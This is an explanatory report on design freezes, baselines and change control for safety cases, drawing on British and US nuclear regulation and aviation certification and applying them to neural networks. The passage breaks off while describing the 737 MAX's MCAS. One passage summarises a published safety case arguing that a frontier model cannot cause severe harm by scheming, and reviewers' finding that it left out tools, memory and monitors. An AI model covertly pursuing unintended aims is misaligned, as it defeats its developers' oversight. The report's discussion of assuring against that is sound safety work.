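# Design freeze and change control for AI systems under safety cases

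## What are a safety case, a design freeze and change control?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a defined system is safe enough for a defined use and setting. Companies that run nuclear plants or build military aircraft write safety cases, and reviewers read them before anyone decides whether the plant may start or the aircraft may fly. The argument is about a particular design, so it can stop applying when the design changes. Engineers therefore declare a design freeze, a point after which every change to the design must go through change control. Change control is a procedure for proposing a change, judging its effect on safety, approving it, testing it and recording it.

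*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces safety cases to energy, petrochemicals and transport, where assurance once meant following detailed product rules. After a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that following rules did not make companies think through the safety of the whole system. With a safety case, the developer has to do that thinking and argue that the system is safe, and reviewers presume it unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise. Buhl and colleagues want developers to make safety cases for frontier AI models, the general-purpose models at or near the limit of current capability. They concede that little empirical evidence shows safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do.

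### Claims, arguments and evidence

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects a safety case to link claims to evidence through arguments. *Safety cases*, ONR's June 2026 guide for its inspectors, defines a claim as a verifiable assertion, an argument as the reasoning that supports it, and evidence as the underlying facts, such as calculations, test results and operating experience. Its sample claim is that reactor fuel keeps its integrity as a barrier to the release of radioactive fission products in normal operation and in anticipated faults. Inspectors should not insist on any particular notation, as long as the logic is there.

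In a smaller, imaginary example, a camera in the nose of an aircraft films the runway, and a neural network warns the pilots of obstacles such as a truck, a deer or a dropped wheel. (A neural network is a program that learns its task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote.) The makers claim that, by day and in clear weather, version 1 of this network detects at least 99% of obstacles wider than half a metre. Their evidence is a test on 10,000 images that they kept out of training, each showing one such obstacle. Version 1 detected 9,920 of the obstacles.

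The argument needs two steps to join them. The first is statistical. If the true detection rate were only 99%, luck alone would produce a score of 9,920 or better about one time in forty, so the makers can reasonably put the true rate at 99% or more. The second is that the test images are a fair sample of what the camera will meet in service. The argument depends mostly on this second step, which further testing on the same images cannot support. If the photographers worked only at large airports with dry grey tarmac, the score holds only for those conditions.

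In a full safety case, this claim would help support a larger one, that the aircraft is acceptably unlikely to hit anything on the runway, along with claims about the camera, the alarm and the pilots' reactions. Suppose the regulator accepts the whole case and approves version 1. The example is realistic. Autonomy Global's trade-press article *Certifying the Future* quotes a speaker on a real system that stopped for an unexpected object on a taxiway with no input from the pilot.

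### One version, one use, one set of assumptions

The UK Ministry of Defence's definition, which ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) reproduces from a defence standard, requires a case that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, explain that the hazards a system poses all lie in its environment, so it makes no sense to talk about safety without specifying that environment. They say this is why the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft, engines and propellers but never software on its own. If the runway network were put unchanged into a drone that lands on rooftops, its approval would not apply there.

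Assumptions limit a case in the same way. ONR wants each safety case to state any limits on its validity, including time periods. Buhl and colleagues sketch such a limit for a frontier model. The developer would allow for a year of expected improvement from better prompting and surrounding software, plus a set amount of further training, and would have to prepare a new safety case once the model had used up that allowance.

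ONR also expects a safety case to represent the plant as it stands, including every past modification. It lists ignoring the cumulative effect of many small changes among the symptoms of a bad case. Its guide reprints findings from Charles Haddon-Cave's review of the loss of an RAF Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, in which 14 service personnel died. Haddon-Cave found that people could read the aircraft's whole safety case from only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site, and that operators at RAF Kinloss did not know the original case existed. He also found that poor safety cases commonly describe old aircraft as designed and ignore how they have since deteriorated.

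AI developers have already had trouble specifying which system a safety case covers. In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Six outside reviewers report in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) that they could not tell whether the case covered only the language model or also its tools, memory and monitors. They drew up their own description of the deployed system, with eleven components, and concluded that Google DeepMind's tests had examined only one, the model itself. The company had extended the case to "immediate successors" within four months, but gave no measurable test of when a successor differed too much for the case to apply. The reviewers had little contact with the company, so a fuller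 definition may exist inside it. Still, they seem right to recommend that developers state when a case ceases to hold, in terms of model version, deployment context and capability, because otherwise, as they put it, even a well-built case "degrades silently".

### Baselines and the freeze

To identify and judge changes to a system, engineers need a record of what it was before. This record, called a baseline, is the approved version of a design and its documents. *Configuration Baselines*, by Metcalf, Hallenbeck and colleagues, describes it as a formally approved snapshot of the system at a specific point in its development.

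Configuration management is the record-keeping that keeps the snapshot of the design accurate. In its Systems Engineering Handbook, NASA asks projects to give every controlled item a unique identifier, keep a running record of proposed and approved changes, and audit the product against its documents. For the runway network, the controlled items would include the file that holds the network, the camera and lens, the code that crops and brightens each frame, the threshold at which the alarm sounds, and both sets of images. If the brightening code is left off the list, a programmer can alter the images the network receives without any change being recorded.

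ONR's *Design Safety Assurance* (2023) describes a typical design process with two freezes, one after the outline design and another after the detailed design, shortly before the safety report that precedes construction. UK reactor assessment also gives the freeze a date, called the design reference point. ONR states that a freeze should not absolutely rule out later changes, but anyone who wants one has to justify it formally and assess its implications, with effort in proportion to the change's importance for safety.

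### How a change goes through

Organisations word the procedure differently, but the steps come in much the same order. Suppose the supplier of the runway camera stops making the lens, and the makers want to fit a different lens.

1. **Propose.** An engineer writes down what would differ from the baseline, and why.
2. **Grade.** Someone sorts the proposal by its possible effect on safety. NASA uses two grades. A major change has a significant impact, for instance on safety, cost or compatibility with other equipment. A minor one corrects documents or processes and leaves parts interchangeable. A new lens in front of a safety system is major.
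3. **Analyse.** Engineers work out what the change touches. The new lens bends the edges of the picture slightly, so a test on images from the old lens no longer quite describes the system.
4. **Approve.** At NASA a configuration control board decides, and its members have the authority to commit the groups they represent. ONR notes that approval normally moves up to senior management as a design matures.
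5. **Test.** The makers fit the lens and repeat the detection test with images taken through it.
6. **Record.** They update the baseline, the drawings and the safety case.

Real projects do not always follow the list in order. A proposal may go back for a higher grade after the analysis, and a board may want test results before it decides.

Step three, change impact analysis, determines which safety evidence is still valid after a change. According to de la Vara, Borg and colleagues (2016), in *An Industrial Survey of Safety Evidence Change Impact Analysis Practice*, engineers may have to add, modify or revoke evidence. The analysis is laborious because a safety case typically contains hundreds of references to other documents, which are themselves revised. Most safety standards require the analysis but give only general guidance on how to do it. Most of the 97 practitioners surveyed, from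 28 countries, did it by hand, and the most frequent difficulty was poor tool support. The survey is a decade old and is weak evidence about today's tools, but the dependence on people tracing links between documents is still relevant when the component being changed is a neural network.

Somebody also has to notice that a change has happened. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which deals with AI in robots and other physical machines, lists the obvious triggers for an impact analysis, such as new sensors or a replaced model. It also lists an altered cloud service, a different group of users and a newly discovered hazard, which few people would call design changes. According to the paper, a claim about a deployed system can lapse without any obvious failure.

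### Freezing the design and freezing the requirements

A freeze can apply to the requirements or to the design. Bloomfield and Rushby describe requirements as what a system is to do, and design as how it is to do it. For the runway system, "detect at least 99% of obstacles wider than half a metre, by day and in clear weather" is a requirement, while the camera, the code and the network are the design. NASA keeps a separate baseline for each. The functional baseline holds the performance requirements and the means of verifying them. The product baseline holds the detailed design, and projects typically set it at a later review.

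The design and the requirements can change independently. The makers might replace the network while the 99% requirement stays the same. Or the regulator might decide that the system must also work at night, in which case the safety case no longer shows what it has to, even though the code hasn't changed.

A design freeze is difficult to time. Engineers who freeze a design too early have not yet found its hazards, and ONR observes that removing hazards is usually most beneficial at the concept stage. After the detailed design freeze, changes take time and money, and they become more expensive once procurement and construction begin. This expense makes people reluctant to change the design. ONR warns that resisting changes because they look difficult harms safety, since necessary changes go unrecognised. Tim Kelly of the University of York calls one result the "apologetic safety case", in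 which the system does not quite work as intended and its developers explain why that is acceptable because they cannot afford a redesign.

Freezing the design late also causes problems. If the runway team replaced the network every week until delivery, the image test, the flight trials and the pilots' training would each have used a different network, and there would be no single system for the safety case to cover.

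Rushing the requirements can do more damage, because a design can fully meet a requirement that is wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby say that no accident of a modern aircraft came from a failure to verify the design against its safety requirements. They attribute all such accidents to failures in requirements validation, the earlier step of checking that the requirements cover the hazards, and cite the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where the developers had not dealt with a fault in a single sensor. They give no accident-by-accident count, so "all" may be too strong, but they have long experience of such systems and the general point is plausible. Leaving requirements open also causes problems, since each late addition sends designers back to finished work. ONR's practice is between the two. Engineers write the safety requirements at the start, update them as necessary during design and confirm them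 when they commission the plant. A project may also freeze the technical standards it designs to, though it still has to assess later changes to them.

### Training, retraining and version 2

A neural network consists mostly of weights, numbers that determine how strongly each part of the network responds to the parts before it. A large network has millions or billions of them. A computer sets the weights during training. It shows the network an image, measures how wrong the network's answer is, adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. Retraining means running all or part of that process again so that the weights change. Fine-tuning is retraining that starts from an existing model.

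A static model finishes training before approval and its weights stay fixed in use, while an adaptive model keeps changing its weights as it operates. The FAA calls these "learned" and "learning" AI and wants a distinct method of safety assurance for each. Military Aerospace's *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* quotes the agency's concern that an adaptive system may change in ways that make it perform worse and so weaken its "original safety profile".

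Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, contrast aircraft software, which stays frozen after certification, with AI systems, which keep changing through retraining, fine-tuning and new data until the old evidence no longer applies. The contrast is somewhat overstated, because a static model's weights are a file of numbers that a maker can lock as firmly as any other software. Lee and colleagues mostly describe how companies choose to run AI products. They make a stronger point about companies that build on somebody else's model. The supplier may update the model without notice, and then the system in use is no longer the one that was assured. When the owner controls the model, retraining can go through the ordinary change control procedure. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) treats retraining this way,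 as a common type of modification that people request and review like any other.

The runway network is static. During its first year in service, the makers collect new images, many from airports with snow on the ground, and fine-tune version 1 on the old and new images together to produce version 2. The camera, code, alarm threshold and requirement do not change. On the original 10,000 test images, version 2 finds 9,950 obstacles, 30 more than version 1, but only version 1 has been approved. In the configuration records, the only change to the equipment on board is one file. However, nearly every weight in that file is different, and the makers cannot identify the ones that deal with snow, which is why a retrained model is hard to grade as a small change.

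## How does nuclear regulation freeze a reactor design and control changes to it?

Nuclear regulators have graded changes to complicated machines for decades, and Britain's regulators publish a lot about how they do it. They offer a Generic Design Assessment (GDA) for new reactors, in which the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the environmental regulators examine a design before anyone has to choose a site. The applicant, usually the company that sells the reactor, pays for ONR's time and writes a generic safety case, which assumes a typical British site. GDA is voluntary, so a company can instead apply directly for a licence to build on a particular site.

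ONR began the first assessments in 2007 and has finished four: the UK EPR (2012), the AP1000 and the UK ABWR (both 2017), and the UK HPR1000 (2022). In March 2026 it was assessing two small modular reactors, from Rolls-Royce and Holtec, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Office for Nuclear Regulation* (2026).

### Three steps

ONR's *Guidance to Requesting Parties on the Generic Design Assessment (GDA) process* (2024) gives each step an indicative length.

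1. **Initiation, 12 months.** The vendor and ONR agree what the assessment will cover. The vendor compares its documents with British expectations, proposes how to close the gaps, and submits its procedure for controlling design changes.
2. **Fundamental assessment, 12 months.** ONR looks for "showstoppers", meaning faults serious enough to rule the design out.
3. **Detailed assessment, 24 months.** ONR examines the evidence, normally across 22 topics from chemistry to human factors. It reads a sample, weighted towards the areas where a weakness would be most dangerous.

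Late or poor documents lengthen the steps. ONR thinks a mature design that a well-established foreign regulator has already assessed could take half the time at best. ONR will not start assessing a design that is too unfinished, partly because its inspectors might end up helping to design the reactor they are supposed to judge.

If ONR is satisfied with the design, it issues a Design Acceptance Confirmation. If significant but solvable problems remain, it can issue an interim confirmation that lists them. Neither document permits construction. The 2024 guidance replaced ONR's *New Nuclear Power Plants* (2019) and kept its rules on freezing and changing a design almost word for word. Most of the new material covers using foreign regulators' work and tailoring an assessment to what the vendor wants. Under the 2019 text, an acceptance lasts ten years, but ONR may reconsider it sooner if the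 design or the relevant standards change.

### The frozen reference

The vendor has to submit a design reference, a list of all the documents that define the plant. It freezes the list on a date called the design reference point. ONR agrees the arrangements in Step 1 and the first design reference point in Step 2. From then on, ONR requires the safety case to "align exactly" with the plant those documents define.

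The match matters even more because ONR reads only a sample, and inspectors who check different systems months apart must assess the same design.

After the freeze, the vendor may want changes as its engineers finish their work, or need them when ONR's questions expose a weakness. ONR asks vendors to keep changes to a minimum unless safety or security calls for them. It expects the vendor to grade each change by its possible effect on safety and security, to have committees oversee the grading and the process, and to have a way to alert ONR to the more significant changes. ONR therefore relies on the vendor's grading to learn which changes to look at. During Steps 2 and 3, it inspects how the vendor applies the procedure. A significant change late in the assessment needs ONR's agreement before it can come within the scope, and the vendor then updates the reference and agrees a new date.

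The vendor also has to control its documents. It submits thousands of pages, revises some and withdraws others, so it keeps a master document submission list that shows the latest version of each document. Every step has a cut-off date, after which ONR accepts no new information for that step, including answers to its own questions. Before acceptance, the vendor brings the design reference and the safety case into line with each other, which is called consolidation. It incorporates the agreed changes and its answers to ONR, and records any commitments it has not yet built into the design. The acceptance cites the consolidated safety case, the design reference and the master list, so that later readers can identify exactly what ONR accepted.

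Vendors, rather than ONR, write the changes. British law obliges companies to reduce risks to a level as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), which means adding safety measures until the next one would cost grossly more than its benefit is worth. In its technical guidance, also titled *New Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), ONR tells vendors to start any change this duty requires without waiting for an instruction. A vendor may therefore have to reopen a newly frozen design halfway through an assessment.

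### The UK EPR's freeze

EDF, the French state-owned utility, and AREVA, a French reactor builder, put the UK EPR through the first round of assessments. They froze its design in December 2008, basing it on the design at that date of Flamanville 3, an EPR under construction in Normandy. Engineers at Flamanville kept changing their reactor, so the frozen UK design began to fall behind it.

ONR's *GDA Close-out for the EDF and AREVA UK EPR™ Reactor* (2013) records the changes to that reactor's design. By the end of Step 4, then the last step of GDA, the regulators had agreed 28 design changes and listed 31 issues that EDF and AREVA had to resolve before construction. Resolving those issues led to another 54 changes in what ONR calls the close-out phase, for a total of 82. Most of the 54 concerned instruments and control systems, fault analysis, the classification of equipment by its importance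 to safety, structural integrity, and lessons from the 2011 Fukushima accident.

Changes proposed before 31 May 2012 went through a six-step process that included a full impact assessment. The other 40 of the 82 changes were proposed later. Because the regulators did not want to exclude late safety improvements, they accepted a fuller safety justification, a provisional grade and a high-level check of what each of these changes affected. They left the full assessment to whichever company eventually built the plant, so these 40 changes entered the accepted design before it was done.

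The final safety report did not describe all of the changes either. EDF and AREVA did record the mismatch. For each change, they wrote a handover package listing the documents they had updated and those a future operator would have to update. This was a reasonable way to end an assessment that might otherwise never have ended, but it falls short of the exact match set out in ONR's current guidance.

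The regulators were stricter about a much larger batch. At the end of 2010, EDF and AREVA asked to add 282 further changes to the British reference to bring it up to date with Flamanville. The companies had put all of these changes in lower grades. The regulators asked for details of 20 and found too little information to confirm the grading. In November 2011 they inspected the work on the system design manuals, which describe each system in detail. A contractor was already updating the manuals to specifications from both companies. AREVA's specification cited a 2010 version of the design, although the regulators had agreed only the 2008 version, and EDF's specification matched neither version. EDF also wanted to add about 100 more changes.

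So three versions of one frozen design were in use at once, and nobody involved seems to have intended it. The regulators told EDF and AREVA that they could either document everything to the same level of detail or leave the 282 out. The companies left out all but a few, which were already in the documents and now went through the normal process. Updating the manuals also became a job for the future operator.

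Consistency checks found other changes that had been only partly incorporated into the design. The 2008 design already included a new layout for underwater fuel storage, with one region instead of two, but a separate change was still needed to cover its effect on the pool's cooling system. In late 2012 the regulators checked a sample of the master list and found two documents missing, because EDF and AREVA had submitted them after issuing the list. The companies corrected it within a week.

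Changes in the top grade also needed an independent safety assessment or peer review. In one case, the reviewers of a new method for classifying equipment finished before the method was complete, and ONR told the future operator to commission another review. ONR judged the companies' arrangements to be robust. That seems generous for the middle of the process but fair for the end, because the regulators found the mismatches and decided what went into the accepted design.

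### Licence conditions 20 and 22

A company must hold a nuclear site licence before it installs a reactor. Two of the licence's 36 standard conditions deal with modifications. Condition 20 applies to design changes to a plant under construction, and condition 22 to modifications and experiments on an existing plant. Under both conditions, the licensee writes its own procedure, which must classify modifications by their safety significance and require documents justifying each one. ONR can insist on approving parts of the procedure. It can also require the licensee to get ONR's consent before starting a modification or moving from one stage of it to the next.

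GDA prepares vendors for this, since ONR expects their change procedures to resemble those licensees use under condition 20. ONR can also set hold points under the licence, as it explains in *Improving design assessment for new nuclear power stations*. A hold point is a legally binding stop before a step that alters the risk, such as starting construction work that matters for nuclear safety.

At Hinkley Point C in Somerset, where EDF's subsidiary NNB GenCo is building two EPRs, work on one design change continued after GDA. EDF and AREVA had proposed to insulate the main reactor components with fibrous material. ONR worried that a burst pipe might tear the material loose and that the fibres would clog the filters that cooling water has to pass through. After GDA, NNB GenCo decided to use metal insulation instead, and it submitted the formal change for ONR's agreement in 2020.

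The switch from fibre to metal insulation affected many other parts of the design. According to *ONR's Regulatory influence on the EPR Design in the UK* (ONR, 2024), metal insulation takes up more room than fibre for the same performance, so engineers had to rearrange the equipment around it. They also altered the filters and reassessed the mechanism that drives the control rods. They had to test the pumps again, even though the pumps had not changed, because different insulation makes different debris and the test data from Flamanville no longer represented the British plant.

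### Seven thousand changes at Hinkley Point C

In January 2024, NNB GenCo announced that Hinkley Point C would cost more and take longer. The company said in its newsletter that the design had been "substantially adapted to meet British regulations with 7,000 design changes", which had added 35% more steel and 25% more concrete. Newspapers repeated the figures and often blamed ONR alone, though the company had not. ONR then reviewed its own role.

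ONR could not identify the 7,000 changes individually. It believes that about 5,000 date from the basic design phase of 2014 to 2018 and another 2,000 from the detailed design stage in 2019. NNB GenCo sorts changes into three types. Type 1 changes have a potentially important safety purpose or a significant effect on cost or schedule. Type 2 changes have no safety purpose and a medium effect on cost, and Type 3 changes are small, typically corrections to documents. Only 7% of the changes in detailed design were Type 1. If that share applies to the 2,000, about 140 of them were Type 1, some because of their effect on cost.

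No breakdown exists for the 5,000 earlier changes. ONR expects that a small percentage of these, too, were changes it prompted for nuclear safety, but it infers this from the detailed design figures. That inference is weak because engineers usually settle the large questions in basic design and the small ones later, so the earlier phase may well have had a higher share of Type 1 changes.

NNB GenCo's case rests more on a few changes with large effects than on the number of changes. When ONR asked which changes it attributed to ONR's regulation, the company named the reliability of safety software, the classification of safety systems, ventilation, components that must never fail, insulation and the volume of concrete. The software change had the longest chain of consequences. The original EPR relied on two computer-based systems for control and protection, and because one company had developed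 the technology behind both, a single bug might have disabled both. Regulators in Britain, Finland and France objected jointly. EDF and AREVA added a hard-wired backup for Britain that uses no software.

The backup needed space and cooling. According to NNB GenCo, the redesign that followed included increasing the protection system's cabinets from 18 to 36, installing larger ventilation plant with its own backups, and adding a floor to each of two buildings. Climate and other site conditions also contributed to the ventilation changes. At Flamanville, where the design was further along when the regulators objected, EDF solved the same problem by duplicating some safety functions between the two existing systems.

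ONR considers the changes it reviewed proportionate and broadly in line with what other regulators wanted. It says EDF and AREVA had proposed or discussed all of them by 2012, which left time to plan. The companies could legally have argued that a change cost grossly more than it was worth, but never did. ONR estimates that the building changes agreed in GDA added less than 5% to the concrete and steel in the main construction contract, and attributes much of the remaining increase to ground conditions, site-specific buildings and lessons from other EPRs. It concedes that the changes took more effort than EDF and AREVA had estimated.

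ONR was reviewing itself, using figures the company supplied, but its evidence is enough to show that British nuclear regulation did not cause most of the extra concrete. Its evidence on cost is less convincing. The 82 changes in GDA can't be compared directly with the 7,000 afterwards, because one agreed change to the control systems probably led to a great many detailed ones later. The number of changes is also a poor measure of how much work they caused, and neither side has published the cost of each change.

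### Tiers of a certified design in the United States

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can certify a reactor design by adopting it as a regulation under Part 52 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR Part 52). The AP1000, for instance, has its own appendix to Part 52. The appendix sorts the design information into tiers, and the tier determines who may change it.

Tier 1 contains the principal features of the design and the inspections and tests that will show whether the finished plant has them. The NRC has to amend the regulation to change Tier 1 for every plant of the type. The owner of a single plant can ask for an exemption. The NRC must refuse if the change would significantly reduce safety, and it also weighs what the country would lose if its plants were less standardized.

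Tier 2 is far larger than Tier 1 and contains the rest of the detailed design and the supporting analysis. A plant's owner may depart from Tier 2 without the NRC's approval if the departure does not change Tier 1 or the plant's binding operating limits and meets a set of written criteria. The exception is information marked with an asterisk, known as "Tier 2*", which the owner may change only with the NRC's prior approval. For the AP1000, part of this restriction ends once the plant has reached full power.

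The American tier system determines much of a change's grading in advance. An owner can look up the tier of the information a change affects and needs to use judgement mainly within Tier 2, whereas a vendor in GDA grades each change as it comes up.

### The tests in 10 CFR 50.59

The tests for Tier 2 closely follow an older rule, 10 CFR 50.59, which governs changes at operating plants. An operator first asks whether a proposal affects a function that the plant's safety analysis report relies on, how the plant performs or controls that function, or the analysis showing that it will work. If so, the operator answers eight questions. If any answer is "yes", the operator must apply to the NRC for a licence amendment before making the change. Any change to the plant's binding operating limits also requires an amendment first.

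Suppose a plant has two standby pumps that cool the reactor after an accident. Each pump has an analogue controller that sets its speed. The manufacturer has stopped making these controllers, and the operator wants to replace them with digital ones, both of the same model. The safety analysis assumes that if either pump fails, the other will cool the reactor alone.

| Would the change… | Two identical digital controllers |
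|---|---|
| make an accident in the analysis more than minimally more frequent? | No. The pumps stand idle in normal running, so their failure cannot start an accident. |
| make a malfunction of safety equipment more than minimally more likely? | No. Each new controller is at least as reliable as the old one. |
| more than minimally worsen the consequences of an accident in the analysis? | No. The pumps start as quickly and move as much water. |
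| more than minimally worsen the consequences of a malfunction in the analysis? | No. Losing one pump does no more harm than before. |
| make a new type of accident possible? | No. |
| make possible a malfunction with a result that the analysis does not cover? | **Yes.** A bug in the shared software could stop both pumps at once. |
| exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material, such as the metal around the fuel? | No. |
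| depart from a method of calculation in the safety analysis report? | No. The engineers use the same methods. |

The operator must therefore apply for an amendment or change its plan. It could fit a digital controller to one pump and a refurbished analogue controller to the other. A software fault would then stop only one pump, which the analysis already allows for, so every answer would be "no". The operator could also try to show that a shared software failure is unlikely enough to set aside, an approach NRC guidance has allowed for some digital equipment since 2018. The operator keeps a written evaluation of each change it makes without approval and sends the NRC a summary at least every two years.

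Seven of the eight answers reveal no problem. The new part is small, does the same job and is no less reliable than the old one. It fails on the remaining question because the two controllers share something that an engineer examining either one alone would not see. The regulators who objected to the EPR's computer systems made the same point on a larger scale.

Before the NRC rewrote the rule in 1999, an operator needed approval for any increase in the probability of an accident. The rule now allows "minimal" increases without approval. This greatly reduces paperwork for operators and the NRC, but small increases can add up unless the operator keeps its safety analysis up to date and judges each new change against the latest version.

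A British operator making the same change under licence condition 22 would grade it with its own procedure instead of answering a national list of questions. British operators generally base the grade on how bad the results could be if the change were badly conceived or carried out. This would probably catch the shared software, since the worst result is the loss of both pumps. British operators have more room for judgement than American ones and more responsibility for using it well, but the process is less predictable for them.

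### Revisions in 2025 and 2026

Both countries are rewriting their rules to build reactors faster. In the United States, a new Part 53 took effect on 29 April 2026. The law firm Stephenson Harwood describes it as an additional licensing option for advanced reactors that leaves the existing rules and pathways in place, so it did not replace the tiers or the eight questions. In May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale within 18 months. In the spring of 2026, NEI Magazine expected several new licensing rules under the order within months. The tiers and tests described above are those that applied before that round of rules.

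British regulators announced their own reforms in May 2026, in *Nuclear regulators publish new frameworks to streamline reactor design assessment* (2026). They want to finish assessing a design within two years, excluding Step 1, compared with the nominal 36 months that Steps 2 and 3 take now. A single framework is due by spring 2027, and ONR's *Guidance on assessment of new nuclear power stations* keeps the present process valid for projects already under way.

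The regulators say they will not lower their safety standards. They expect to save time partly by asking for more at the start, because ONR has found that assessments go fastest when the design is stable and all the documents arrive on the first day. They are therefore tightening the entry requirements for Steps 2 and 3 and warning vendors that significant design changes during an assessment will prolong it. These terms would have been hard for EDF and AREVA to meet, since they had 282 changes in hand two years after their design freeze.

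## How does aviation control changes to a certified design, and how has that failed?

A manufacturer may build thousands of airliners to one design, so aviation regulators approve the design and then require every aircraft to match it. The approval is called a type certificate, and the design it covers is the type design. *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*, in the online US federal regulations (eCFR), lists the contents of a type design, including the drawings and specifications that define the product; the dimensions, materials and processes that determine its strength; and its mandatory maintenance limits. The applicant submits these with test reports and calculations. The FAA issues the certificate if it finds that the design meets the rules and that nothing about it makes the aircraft unsafe.

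A European certificate also contains the aircraft's operating limitations and its certification basis, the set of dated rules that the design had to meet. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) therefore counts a new operating limit as a change to the certificate, even if no part of the aircraft changes.

Neither system has a single freeze date like Britain's design reference point for reactors. A manufacturer can keep revising an aircraft during development. But once it has shown that a test aircraft matches the drawings, it may not alter that aircraft before handing it to the FAA for testing. The design as a whole becomes fixed when the FAA issues the certificate.

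### Minor and major changes

Any later change to the type design is either minor or major. eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates* defines a minor change as one with "no appreciable effect" on weight, balance, strength, reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness. Every other change is major. The European definition is almost identical.

"Appreciable" is open to interpretation, and EASA's *21.A.90A Scope* narrows it with guidance and examples. A change should normally be major if it alters the operating limitations, if the applicant proposes a method of showing compliance that regulators have not accepted for such a change, or if engineers must redo a considerable part of the original analysis. It should also be major if it affects a function whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. EASA's examples include cutting a cargo door into the fuselage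 and adjusting flight-control software in a way that makes the aircraft harder to handle. EASA expects applicants to record their reasons for each classification and to consult the agency when in doubt.

The grade determines who approves the change. In the United States, a manufacturer can approve a minor change using a method the FAA has accepted, before sending the agency any data. For a major change, the manufacturer must supply the data, show that the change and the areas it affects comply with the rules, and certify that it has done so. The FAA can delegate much of the checking to authorised employees of the manufacturer.

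In Europe, EASA or a design organisation it has approved can approve a minor change. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/897* (2019) also lets design organisations approve certain major changes of limited novelty, if they have handled similar changes well under EASA's supervision. A company other than the certificate holder, such as a firm that fits new cabins, can also make a major change, but it needs a supplemental type certificate.

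Some changes are too large for any of these routes. Under the US rules, a manufacturer must apply for a new type certificate if a change in design, power, thrust or weight is so extensive that the FAA would have to repeat nearly the whole investigation. Manufacturers rarely have to do this. The FAA first certified the Boeing 737 in 1967 and has approved every later generation, including the 737 MAX, as an amendment to the same certificate. A separate test, the changed product rule, determines which edition of the safety rules an amended design must meet.

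### Software configuration under DO-178C

Engineers can measure how often a pump or valve breaks, but Rapita Systems' *Efficient verification through the DO-178C life cycle* explains that there is no agreed way to calculate how often a software design error will cause a failure. Aviation authorities therefore regulate how developers write, check and change software. The main standard is DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in December 2011. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts it as one way, but not the only way, to comply with the regulations.

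DO-178C has up to 71 objectives for developers to meet, depending on the harm the software could do. The levels run from A, for software that could contribute to a catastrophic failure, to E, for software with no effect on safety. Levels B, C and D correspond to hazardous, major and minor failures. A major failure is a moderately serious event in flight, but aviation also uses "major" for changes that need closer approval.

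Under DO-178C, developers must give every configuration item an unambiguous label. An item can be a piece of code, a requirements document or a set of test procedures, and any change to it, however small, requires a new label. Once developers set a baseline, they may not alter it. To make a change, they must create a new baseline through change control and keep a trace back to the old one. They must also label the tools that turn source code into the program loaded on the aircraft, because a new version of a tool can produce a different program from the same code. These duties continue for as long as the equipment is in service.

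A change often begins with a problem report, which describes a fault, the item and version affected, and eventually the correction. Rapita Systems says that a change control board usually decides whether to accept, defer or reject the change. Reviewers consider its effect on the requirements for the whole system and pass their findings to the people responsible for the safety assessment, which identifies how the system can fail and how bad each failure would be. If a fault found in testing comes from a design mistake, the developers correct the design, then the code, and then repeat the checks that follow.

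Full control of every document would be slow, so the standard has two control categories. Control Category 1 requires baselines, problem reports, formal change review and formal release. Control Category 2 requires only labels, traceability, protection from unauthorised changes and safe storage. For Level A software, the source code is in Category 1, while test results and the problem reports themselves are in Category 2.

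The FAA expects a change impact analysis when developers modify approved software. Its *Best Practices for Airborne Software Development Assurance* (2017) advises them to start from a named baseline, list the problems they are correcting and the functions they are adding, and then examine the parts the change affects as well as the parts they edited.

### One changed number

In a hypothetical airliner, Level A software limits how far the rudder can move. Pilots need the full range at low speed, but a large movement at high speed could break the tail, so the software narrows the range as the aircraft accelerates. Because airspeed readings jump about in gusts, it uses their average over the past second. Airlines report that the limit still wavers in rough air, and an engineer proposes averaging over four seconds instead.

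The board accepts the problem report against version 3.2 and asks for an impact analysis. A longer average smooths the speed reading but delays it. In steady acceleration, the reading lags behind the actual speed by half the averaging period, so lengthening the average from one second to four would increase the lag from half a second to two seconds. In the steepest dive in the safety assessment, speed increases by 3 knots every second, so the error would grow from 1.5 knots to 6. The safety assessment allows an error of up to 5 knots, so the engineers choose a three-second average, which gives an error of 4.5 knots.

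They also trace every other use of the averaged speed and find that the overspeed warning relies on it. With a three-second average, the warning would sound a second later, which nobody intended. The engineers therefore keep the old average for the warning and calculate a separate one for the rudder. This uses more memory and processing time. FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2011), written for the previous version of the standard, gave less than 5% spare memory or less than 10% spare processing time as examples of margins that might affect safety. The computer still has more than that to spare.

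Under EASA's guidance, the change is major because a failure of the rudder limit could be catastrophic. For a function whose failure would be less serious, changing only a number might be minor if the developers had already verified the software over a range that includes the new value, but here they have also added new code.

The engineers correct the requirement that specified one second, then the design, code and tests. They test the rudder limit and the overspeed warning, label the result version 3.3 and trace it to version 3.2. They also record in the safety assessment that the lag now uses 4.5 of the 5 knots allowed. Without that entry, the next engineer to propose a small delay could easily assume most of the allowance was still available.

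### Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s had and mounted them higher and further forward. At a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, the engine casings produced extra lift. Because of this lift, pilots approaching a stall would have felt less resistance from the control column than the rules require. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

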